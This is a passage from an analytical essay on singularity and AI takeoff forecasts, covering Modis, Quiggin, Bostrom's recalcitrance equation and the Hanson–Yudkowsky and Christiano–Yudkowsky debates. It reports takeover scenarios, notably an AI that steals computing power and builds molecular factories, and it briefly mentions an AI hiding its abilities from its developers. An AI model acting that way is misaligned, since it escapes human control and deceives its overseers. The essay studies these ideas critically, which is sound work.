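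The fairest test of the prediction would repeat Modis's procedure. It would ask people in several fields for the 25 most important turning points since the Big Bang, as he had asked Boyer, then merge their answers and count how many fall in 2025. Because the length is fixed, anyone who adds a recent event must drop an older one. To confirm the prediction, at least four events from 2025 would have to rank with nuclear energy or the internet, which is hard to imagine. The exponential had also failed well before then. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, written twenty years after the original paper, Modis noted that he had seen none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018.

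That result supports the logistic less than it may seem to. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the internet. This gap is closer to the 38 years his logistic predicted than to the exponential's 13. But the two previous gaps on his revised list were 46 years each, so by his own dates milestones have started to arrive faster again.

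Modis has also moved the peak. In 2002 he placed the fastest change around 1990, but his new curve peaks with AI. The new formula puts the next milestone around 2050, 27 years after the previous one, and the one after that about 35 years later. The slowdown would therefore not appear as a longer gap until the 2080s.

Counting milestones was enough to refute an exponential that reached infinity around 2022. But two or three milestones a century are too few to show whether change is still accelerating at a gentler rate. The failure of that exponential also doesn't refute Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he calculated from the amount of computing a dollar buys.

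### Do recent events only look crowded?

Both curves assume that milestones have become more frequent. Modis questioned even this assumption at the end of his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree. Everyone knows more about recent events, so fewer events stand out the further back one looks. Modis thought this alone could explain the apparent increase.

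A simple model supports him. If important events happen at a steady rate, and an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age, the list will have as many events from between 100 and 200 years ago as from between one and two million years ago. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present, just as Kurzweil's do. Somebody making a list in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, apparently heading for a singularity that year. Comparing lists from different periods could therefore help to separate the two explanations, because the predicted date would stay the same if the singularity were real but move with the date of the list if fading memory produced it.

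Combining many lists doesn't remove a bias they share, and these lists were less independent than they looked. Kurzweil counted fifteen sources, but Modis pointed out that one was an average Modis himself had made of thirteen others. Modis had also supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and another list came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates.

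These problems seriously weaken the milestone chart as evidence for a law of history. They don't affect the chart of computing per dollar, which records the performance and price of actual machines.

### What cheaper computing buys

The computing chart shows how fast machines calculate, while Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes the singularity as fundamentally a claim about the growth of machine intelligence. Kurzweil needed his forecasts about software and brain science to connect faster calculation to greater intelligence.

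Modis made the same objection, that speed of calculation is not intelligence, but added some weaker arguments. He thought, for example, that people would stop wanting more computing power long before it reached a physical limit, as they had stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. By 2026 demand for computing was still growing fast, and companies were building data centres in the expectation that it would keep growing.

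The economist John Quiggin's argument centres on whether demand keeps up. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) took Moore's law seriously and asked what a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing over twenty years would do to the economy. In one scenario, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, so computing becomes a negligible part of the economy and the rest carries on as usual. In the other, digital technology takes over one activity after another, and each begins to improve at the pace of computing. His example was communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades before technical progress jumped to about 70% a year around 1990.

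Which scenario follows depends on the *elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which people increase their use of something when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, use grows faster than the price falls and total spending rises. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold price fall at different constant elasticities.

| Elasticity | Computing used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
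| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 3% of the original |
| 0.9 | 500 times as much | half |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | double |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge because the economy keeps growing at its familiar rate of about 3% a year only if the elasticity is very close to one. In 2005 he thought the true value was slightly above one. He remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but did not rule out a period of unprecedented growth.

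Kurzweil's equations assume ever-growing spending on computation. If the elasticity is below one, cheaper computing reduces that spending unless something else raises it. Quiggin's condition also matters for the shape of the transition, because the price of computing could fall smoothly while the economy changed abruptly once computing became good enough to replace other ways of doing things.

Quiggin reposted the review twice in late 2026. In October, he introduced it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) by saying that it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and growth. In November, he applied it to the falling price of AI output in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that the elasticity had stayed close to one for decades. If superintelligent agents arrived, AI would take over the economy. Otherwise, it might transform a few fields,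 such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, and investors might lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a little more plausible but thought nobody could be sure. Past values of the elasticity are a weak guide to which outcome to expect, because it can change as AI improves. A system that can do a whole job is worth buying in much larger quantities than one that only speeds up part of it.

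### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil answered predictions of a ceiling by arguing that a new paradigm restarts growth when the old one levels off. Modis accepted that S-curves follow one another, but argued that the whole series eventually levels off too. Italian railways, for example, spread in three waves that together formed one larger S-curve. In Modis's model, the waves grow larger and longer until the middle of the overall curve, then smaller and shorter. Shortening waves, which Kurzweil reads as acceleration, can therefore be a sign that growth is nearing its limit.

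Deciding between them requires measuring how much each wave adds. Modis's milestone analysis cannot provide that measurement, because in it he assumes that a shorter gap between milestones means a larger change. In his model of successive waves, he assumes the opposite, pairing shorter cycles with smaller steps.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive waves to AI itself. They fitted three overlapping logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the third wave, deep learning, grows fastest in mid-2024 and fades between about 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another wave. A separate fit to the number of AI papers on a preprint server gave similar dates.

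The study counts systems and papers, and doesn't directly measure what the systems can do. Like Modis's milestones, all systems have equal weight, however capable they are. The choice of what to count also changes the answer. By the study's fitted curve, about 95 well-known AI systems appeared in 2025 alone, compared with about 70 in the whole twentieth century, so Modis's seemingly absurd prediction for 2025 comes true if we count these systems.

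The data also ended before the slowdown began. The midpoint for all systems together falls after the last observation, and the later decline follows from the symmetry of the logistic curve. The three-wave model has an R-squared of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential, but a close fit is easier to achieve with smooth running totals and many adjustable parameters. A very different formula, the log-periodic power law, did almost as well, scoring 168.9 against the three-wave model's 168.6 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Physicists have used this formula to study financial bubbles, and in its usual form it has a critical date at which growth becomes infinitely fast. The data could therefore hardly distinguish a wave near its peak from growth towards a finite-time singularity.

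The forecast slowdown is compatible with AI's strong progress in 2026, when it proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. On the fitted curve, new systems would still be appearing at 92% of the peak rate at the end of that year, and the rate would not fall to half its peak until 2032. Even then, continued growth would not clearly refute the model, because Jin and colleagues expect the next wave to begin quietly before the current one ends.

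## From the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to Bostrom's three takeoff speeds, 2008–2014

Curves fitted to the past couldn't show what would happen once machines did the work of improving machines, because that had never happened. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that step on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about "foom", their name for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

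### One project or a whole economy

Hanson expected AI to arrive the way earlier economic revolutions had. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries. Each technology would help people invent the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Companies would buy, copy and build on each other's advances, so no single project would get far ahead.

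The 2013 ebook of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate opens with Hanson asking whether investors should fund "UberTool", an imaginary firm that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow everyone else. Hanson argued that such loops are common, since toolmakers use tools, but that they usually fade or their benefits spread to other firms. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built the mouse and other aids to thinking in the 1960s and hoped to use them to invent better ones. Engelbart's ideas eventually reached almost every desk, but his laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry.

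Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be different, because humans had improved their tools but not the brains they used to design them. An AI could rewrite the software it thinks with, run the new version at once and keep the gains to itself. He therefore expected the intelligence explosion to happen inside one system.

How fast the improvement goes and how widely it spreads are separate questions, but the first affects the second. If rivals can copy any advance within four weeks, a project that doubles its ability every year is never more than about 5% ahead of them, while one that doubles its ability every week can be up to sixteen times as capable.

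A post on the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson, arguing that any superintelligence would emerge gradually and in many places, and that observation is a better guide than imagining somebody smart enough to make himself smarter. But Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which observations were relevant. Hanson relied on centuries of economic history, in which the inventors were always human. Yudkowsky appealed to human evolution, which changed the brain without an engineer.

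Hanson's view also allowed for much faster growth than "gradual" suggests. He had estimated how long the world economy took to double in each era. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the figures as 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industrial society. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, and at that rate the economy would grow 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others, and much less about whether growth could become extraordinarily fast.

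### What an AI gets back from thinking about AI

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to reframe the debate as a question about returns on investment. An AI uses some of its thinking power to improve its algorithms or hardware, which gives it more thinking power to use. Whether the process dies out or takes off depends on the size of that gain.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

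The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,160 generations of neutrons in both cases, so the difference in speed comes entirely from how long a generation lasts. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the example separates two easily confused quantities, the return on each round of improvement and the time a round takes. An AI could get a modest return on each round and still take off quickly if the rounds were short. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for someone to build new chip factories.

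Yudkowsky then describes three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more computing. If 1,000 units of work bring a return equal to their base-10 logarithm, the AI gets 3 units back. Reinvesting those gives it 1,003 units and a return of 3.0013, and further rounds barely increase the return. People might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ humans.

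In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would do a small part of the world's thinking at first and a larger part as it got cheaper, so growth would speed up continuously. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

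He himself defended the "intelligence explosion", with k far above 1. Evolution, he argued, did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improving a brain became exponentially harder, the later step should have taken far longer. And since humans never reinvested their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, an AI that did so should be able to grow faster than they had. In his scenario, such an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. It then works out how to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories.

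The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best. It rests on two intervals, and Yudkowsky calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also had no goal, so the time it took is a poor guide to the effort an engineer would need. One detail of the scenario has turned out differently, since DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without being able to improve itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky presented the matter as an open problem and asked each side to write down its curve of returns so that the curves could be tested against history.

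### Slow, moderate and fast

Bostrom took up the same problem the following year. He mostly avoids the word "singularity", because people use it in too many senses and it has picked up an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". He writes about an intelligence explosion instead. He also says that the case for taking one seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", so his argument would hold even if all of Modis's objections to Kurzweil's milestones were right. But the argument gives no date. Bostrom treats the time until a takeoff and the length of the takeoff as separate questions, and thinks a takeoff could be a very long way off and still be over quickly once it begins.

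Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning when a machine matches the general intelligence of an ordinary adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country. The machine then passes the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that. He fixes both human levels as they were in 2014 so that they don't change over time.

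| Takeoff | How long it lasts | What people have time for |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Trying one approach after another, training experts, negotiating treaties, building new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Applying the institutions and security systems that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carrying out simple responses planned in advance |

Bostrom expected a moderate takeoff to be the most turbulent. It would last long enough for workers to lose their jobs and protest, and for governments and companies to compete for advantage, but might be too short for a considered response. A small group could also keep a moderate takeoff secret. In a fast takeoff, outsiders would have to intervene before it began.

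The speed of a takeoff also affects whether one project would win. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before another starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, as Hanson expected.

Kurzweil's forecast does not fit neatly into this scheme. He puts 16 years between human-level machine intelligence and the Singularity, which falls between "years" and "decades", so the standard example of a gradual transition is close to Bostrom's moderate takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later defined a slow takeoff by the pace of economic growth rather than by how long the takeoff lasts.

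Bostrom admitted that a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries. He nevertheless thought a slow takeoff improbable, for reasons he put into an equation.

### Effort divided by resistance

The equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point takes 20, the system gains 5 points a year. It would gain 10 if the team doubled its effort or if recalcitrance fell by half.

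Recalcitrance often rises as the work proceeds, because people make the easy improvements first, but it can fall again. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy because few places remain. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better organisation improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year, and anyone who selects embryos for intelligence has to wait for them to grow up. He thought recalcitrance could be low for machines near human level, and he looked at their software, data and hardware.

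For software, Bostrom gives two cases in which a small improvement could have a large effect. In the first, researchers are missing a single insight, and finding it takes the system from below human level to far above it. In the second, a system has a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and always uses whichever solution is better. If the specialised part scores 100 and the general part starts at 20 and gains 10 points a month, the system's score doesn't move for eight months, and its recalcitrance looks infinite. The score then rises by 10 points a month, though nobody is working any harder. This would surprise people who track only the overall score, but testing the general part separately would show steady improvement throughout. Bostrom adds the idea behind Yudkowsky's linear takeover, that the human range may be narrow.

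In his argument about data, which he calls *content*, Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. Its ignorance would roughly cancel out its speed and memory, so it would count as human-level. Within a few weeks it could read the entire Library of Congress and become superintelligent. Bostrom calls such a ready supply of improvements an *overhang*. He adds that the AI must reach human level before it has absorbed the material. Developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still well below human level, so this overhang helped the models climb towards that level and is mostly unavailable for a leap beyond it.

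More hardware can help because anyone with human-level software can use it to run more copies or run them faster. For a system that runs on one personal computer, a million dollars would buy several thousand times as much computing power. Special chips might multiply that by another ten or a hundred, but new factories would take years. Bostrom concedes that a system that already needs a supercomputer would be much harder to scale up, and today's leading models need very large data centres. Part of the hardware overhang still remains, because the computers that train a model can run many copies of it afterwards.

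Even if all these gains were available, each could happen only once. A thousandfold increase in hardware amounts to about ten doublings, after which further growth requires building more computers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objected that both the hardware and the content overhang had probably been used up already. This would leave the case for a fast takeoff depending mainly on optimization power.

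### The crossover, and two curves from one equation

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. At first, people do most of the work. When a system looks promising, its developers hire more researchers and buy more computers, and the rest of the world may join in. Later, the system contributes more and more. He calls the point where it supplies over half of the effort the *crossover*, although he notes that this may be a drawn-out period with no sharp boundary. From then on, most of any gain in the system's ability goes directly into improving it further.

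A box in the book works out two cases. In one, recalcitrance is a constant k, and the system, whose intelligence is I, does all the work, so that effort equals I. The equation becomes

dI/dt = I/k,

whose solution is the exponential I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. The doubling time is about 0.7k, and the equation doesn't say whether that is a minute or a decade. Bostrom thought it could be seconds if the improvements needed only software. With a doubling time of one minute, the system would improve a thousandfold in ten minutes. An ordinary exponential, with no singularity anywhere, can therefore produce the fastest of his takeoffs.

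In the other case, people supply a constant effort c and ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. Constant effort gives steady exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to ability, so Bostrom sets it at 1/I. Now add the system's own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

Once I is much larger than c, this is nearly dI/dt = I², the same hyperbola as in Solomonoff's loop. The crossover comes when I equals c. Solving the equation from there gives the time needed to reach any level:

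t = (1/c) × ln(2I/(I + c)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An 18-month doubling time makes 1/c about 26 months. The next doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, and ability goes to infinity after 18 months, as the box states. It also says that ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, which is slightly too early. At 17.9 months the increase is about 260-fold, and it reaches a thousand some two days later.

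The curve has no break at the crossover. By the same equation, the last three doublings before the crossover take 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months, and the next three take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Even Bostrom's explosive example is continuous in Kurzweil's sense until the date when the formula fails. Bostrom expected physical limits, if nothing else, to end the growth before then.

The explosion results from the assumption about recalcitrance, which is all that differs between the columns of the table below. Each column starts at the crossover with the same ability, recalcitrance and effort, and people keep contributing at a constant rate. The bottom row shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if people did all the work.

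| Ability compared with the crossover | Recalcitrance falls in proportion to ability | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | 18 months | 13 years | 2,150 years |
| 1,000 times, people only | 15 years | 2,160 years | 1.1 million years |

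Bostrom claims that the feedback loop tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been, and it does so in every column of the table. But the takeoff can still be slow. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the loop shortens the takeoff by more than a million years, yet it still lasts over two thousand. Bostrom also says that a fast or moderate takeoff is possible when recalcitrance is constant or rises slightly. That is true too, provided the starting pace is fast enough. At the pace used here, if recalcitrance doubled over the whole thousandfold gain, the takeoff would lengthen from 13 years to about 20.

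The time to a thousandfold gain varies by a factor of more than 1,400 across the columns, but the length of the first doubling varies only by a factor of two, so people living through that doubling would have trouble telling which column described their situation.

### A quantity nobody had measured

Bostrom set recalcitrance at 1/I based on the historical growth of computing, assuming that human effort had been constant. Effort had in fact grown, and Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that Moore's law looks slower once this is taken into account, though he suggests that progress in software might make up the difference. If research effort had grown as fast as performance, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the explosion would become ordinary exponential growth. If effort had doubled only half as often as performance, recalcitrance would have fallen in inverse proportion to the square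 root of ability, and the equation would still reach infinity in finite time. Researchers did not begin to estimate these returns to effort from data on AI research until years later.

The scale is also a problem, because setting effort equal to intelligence means that a system twice as intelligent does twice as much useful design work. That may be reasonable if I is the number of copies of a program or the speed at which they run, but it makes little sense if I is measured in IQ points. Bostrom says the equation is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, but his two worked cases need a numerical scale.

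*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's book is its thin account of what intelligence is. *Machine Learning Futures 6*, a 2016 blog post, makes a similar complaint using machine tools as a comparison. Engineers long ago built tools that make other tools more precisely than any human hand could, which led to a kind of runaway in precision that physical limits have restrained. Engineers can follow this process because they measure precision by the tolerance of the finished parts. Bostrom has no such measure for intelligence, and the post argues that he combines different aspects of it into worst cases.

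Together, these objections amount to a charge that Bostrom assumes what he should show. Recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation balance once the effort and the gain are known, so the equation fits any history. A forecast needs an independent reason to expect a particular value in the future. Bostrom offers several ways in which recalcitrance *could* be low, but accepting that they are all possible doesn't tell a reader how probable any of them is. *Superintelligence 6* describes the case for a relatively fast takeoff as one of the most controversial arguments in his book, sets it out step by step, and finds it unconvincing.

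Bostrom acknowledges much of this, writing that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized" and that nobody can exclude a slow takeoff. His evidence supports these cautious statements better than his claim, near the start of the same chapter, that a takeoff, if one occurs, "will likely be explosive".

In a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), who leads an open-source project to build human-level AI, complains that Bostrom makes the same shift from "possible" to "quite likely" throughout the book, without much justification. He singles out the description of a fast takeoff, in which the "game" may be lost before anyone notices. He asks why people should see the creation of new minds as a game of us against them, when the AI might help humanity enormously or simply leave. But Goertzel misquotes the passage, making it sound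 more certain than it is. In his version nobody "even notices" anything unusual, while the book says that nobody "need even notice".

Goertzel criticises Bostrom's view of what a superintelligence would do, but largely accepts his view of how soon it would follow human-level AI. According to Goertzel, Bostrom expected that gap to last years rather than decades. Goertzel agreed, and thought it would be significantly shorter than Kurzweil's 16 years. He also agreed that science often moves in small steps until a breakthrough changes everything. The best-known early critique of the book therefore doesn't support a slow takeoff. It doesn't supply the missing measurement either, since Goertzel presents his view of the gap as his own judgement.

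### Bostrom since 2024

In BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, a conversation about his 2024 book on what life might be like if AI goes well, Bostrom briefly mentions scenarios in which the economy doubles every few months. Doubling every three months would mean sixteenfold growth in a year, far faster than anything in history but slower than the two-week doublings he had derived from Hanson's figures ten years earlier. These scenarios describe growth once advanced AI exists, and leave open how long it takes to reach superintelligence.

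Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched, given that waiting makes it safer but means more of them die before it arrives. His model assumes a single launch for simplicity, but he says in a footnote that superintelligence may instead arrive through a "more continuous and distributed process" of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. That is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a takeoff lasting hours. Bostrom presents it only as a possibility and says the main considerations would still apply.

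The model also allows time after human-level AI is available, when developers study the finished system and raise its capabilities slowly. Safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, then somewhat less quickly for about a year. For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach human-level AI fast and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This assumes that the developers can hold the system back while they work on it. The fast takeoff he described in 2014 left no such interval, so the outcome depended on preparations made beforehand. The new paper doesn't withdraw that scenario or estimate how likely it is, and Bostrom deliberately leaves the line between human-level AI and superintelligence undefined.

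## The reply that change would be fast but continuous, 2015–2021

Paul Christiano, like Bostrom, expected AI to improve itself at a runaway pace, but like Hanson he doubted that anybody would reach that pace suddenly. He set out these views in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky criticised the essay section by section three years later, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the criticism and the chat.

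Christiano's main claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal. He reasons that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

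### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano turned this claim into a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The table converts these doubling times into annual growth rates.

| Output doubles in | Annual growth | Output after ten years |
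|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.3 times as much |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

The first row is the average for the twentieth century, according to Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, which puts growth at 0.1% a year for the seventeen centuries before 1700 and 0.5% from 1700 to 1820. Christiano's "slow" takeoff needs four years of growth at almost seven times the twentieth-century average, a rate the world economy has never come close to, and then even faster growth.

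The ratio of four to one has more precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output had doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. The earlier one roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are sparse.

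Even hyperbolic growth can pass this test. On a hyperbola with r = 2, doublings of four years, two years and one year follow each other, so the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. The takeoff counts as slow, although the formula reaches infinity eight years after the four-year doubling starts. Any hyperbola with r up to 3 passes. Christiano had this kind of growth in mind. In the chat, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that, which is Solomonoff's loop with different starting numbers.

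AI output can also grow at a constant rate and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to that level. With a little growth in human output as well, the total more than doubled, so the takeoff was slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year and human output grows by 3%, the one-year doubling begins when AI makes up only about a ninth of the total. Total output has grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so this takeoff is fast.

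The test measures how sharply economic growth accelerates, which depends on how fast AI grows as well as on whether its progress is continuous. Christiano was not very sure the world would pass it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky on thresholds

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He argued that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas may have almost none of the impact. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the successful one.

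Christiano argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour. He returned to his example of the nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out at a k of 0.999 but grows at 1.001.

The arithmetic of chain reactions partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. If each improvement leads to k further improvements, and k is below 1, one improvement by a human researcher eventually produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If k rises continuously, AI will therefore multiply researchers' work many times over before k reaches the threshold of 1, as Christiano expected. But this warning lasts only as long as k takes to rise from 0.9 to 1. The formula doesn't determine whether that takes five years or an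 afternoon, and Yudkowsky noted that Fermi's pile had been "almost but not quite critical" only an hour before it went critical.

Christiano thought AI progress would be gradual because so many people would be working on it. He argued that large jumps happen where few people have made a serious effort. Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano answered that individual programmers had built the best earlier programs, so a large laboratory could get a few years ahead of the trend just by working on Go. He expected self-improving AI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and made all the easy improvements. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

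Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right projects. Governments had spent heavily on weapons research before the first nuclear reactor, and companies had spent billions on software before AlphaGo, but hardly any of that money went towards the designs that worked. A small team could likewise find the crucial idea in AI even if the industry was huge.

They also disagreed about how fast AI would be improving when it overtook human researchers. Christiano argued that the two must be improving AI at about the same speed at that point. Human researchers took something like a year to make AI systems twice as useful, so AI would also need about a year when it drew level. He saw no reason why it should overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. Bostrom's worked example of an explosion is consistent with this, since the very short doublings come well after the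 crossover.

### From ape to human

Yudkowsky considered human evolution the best evidence of a threshold in intelligence. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

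Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for any of these things. It selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, so small changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems from the start and will make such changes as soon as they can. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company's sales will leap when it sets one up, but few companies miss such an obvious gain.

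Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still got from ape to human by adding a fairly small number of genes. He concluded that, whatever evolution was selecting for, some small changes must open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on one. Christiano's argument explains why such a change was available in apes. It makes a similar surprise in AI less likely but doesn't rule one out, because developers can only make the changes they know about. Yudkowsky, however, was generalising from a single case, the evolution of humans.

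The comparison also shows how short a continuous transition could be. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimpanzees and humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* maps the 500 million years since the Cambrian period onto the history of AI since 1955, though it admits the mapping is forced. On that scale, seven million years correspond to about one year of AI history.

### Regulation, and a bet on mathematics

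Yudkowsky also objected that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because governments would keep earlier systems out of most of the economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then had to wait years for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. He thought regulation held back houses, aircraft and self-driving cars in much the same way. An AI hiding its abilities from its developers would also leave little trace in economic output.

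Christiano listed things that companies could still make more cheaply, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might block all this, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. He also expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, largely in the hope of future profits. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

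This objection is stronger against Christiano's test than against his claim about the technology. If regulators hold back AI's economic effects until late, world output could go straight from ordinary growth to doubling in one year, even though the systems themselves improve smoothly. Max More made much the same point about slow institutions to Kurzweil in 2002.

The two men struggled to find a bet, since both expected most trends to continue until shortly before the end. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely, so the result should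 double anyone's odds on his view relative to Christiano's. But it is weak evidence about takeoff, because Christiano had said at the time that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic impact.

### How often technologies jump

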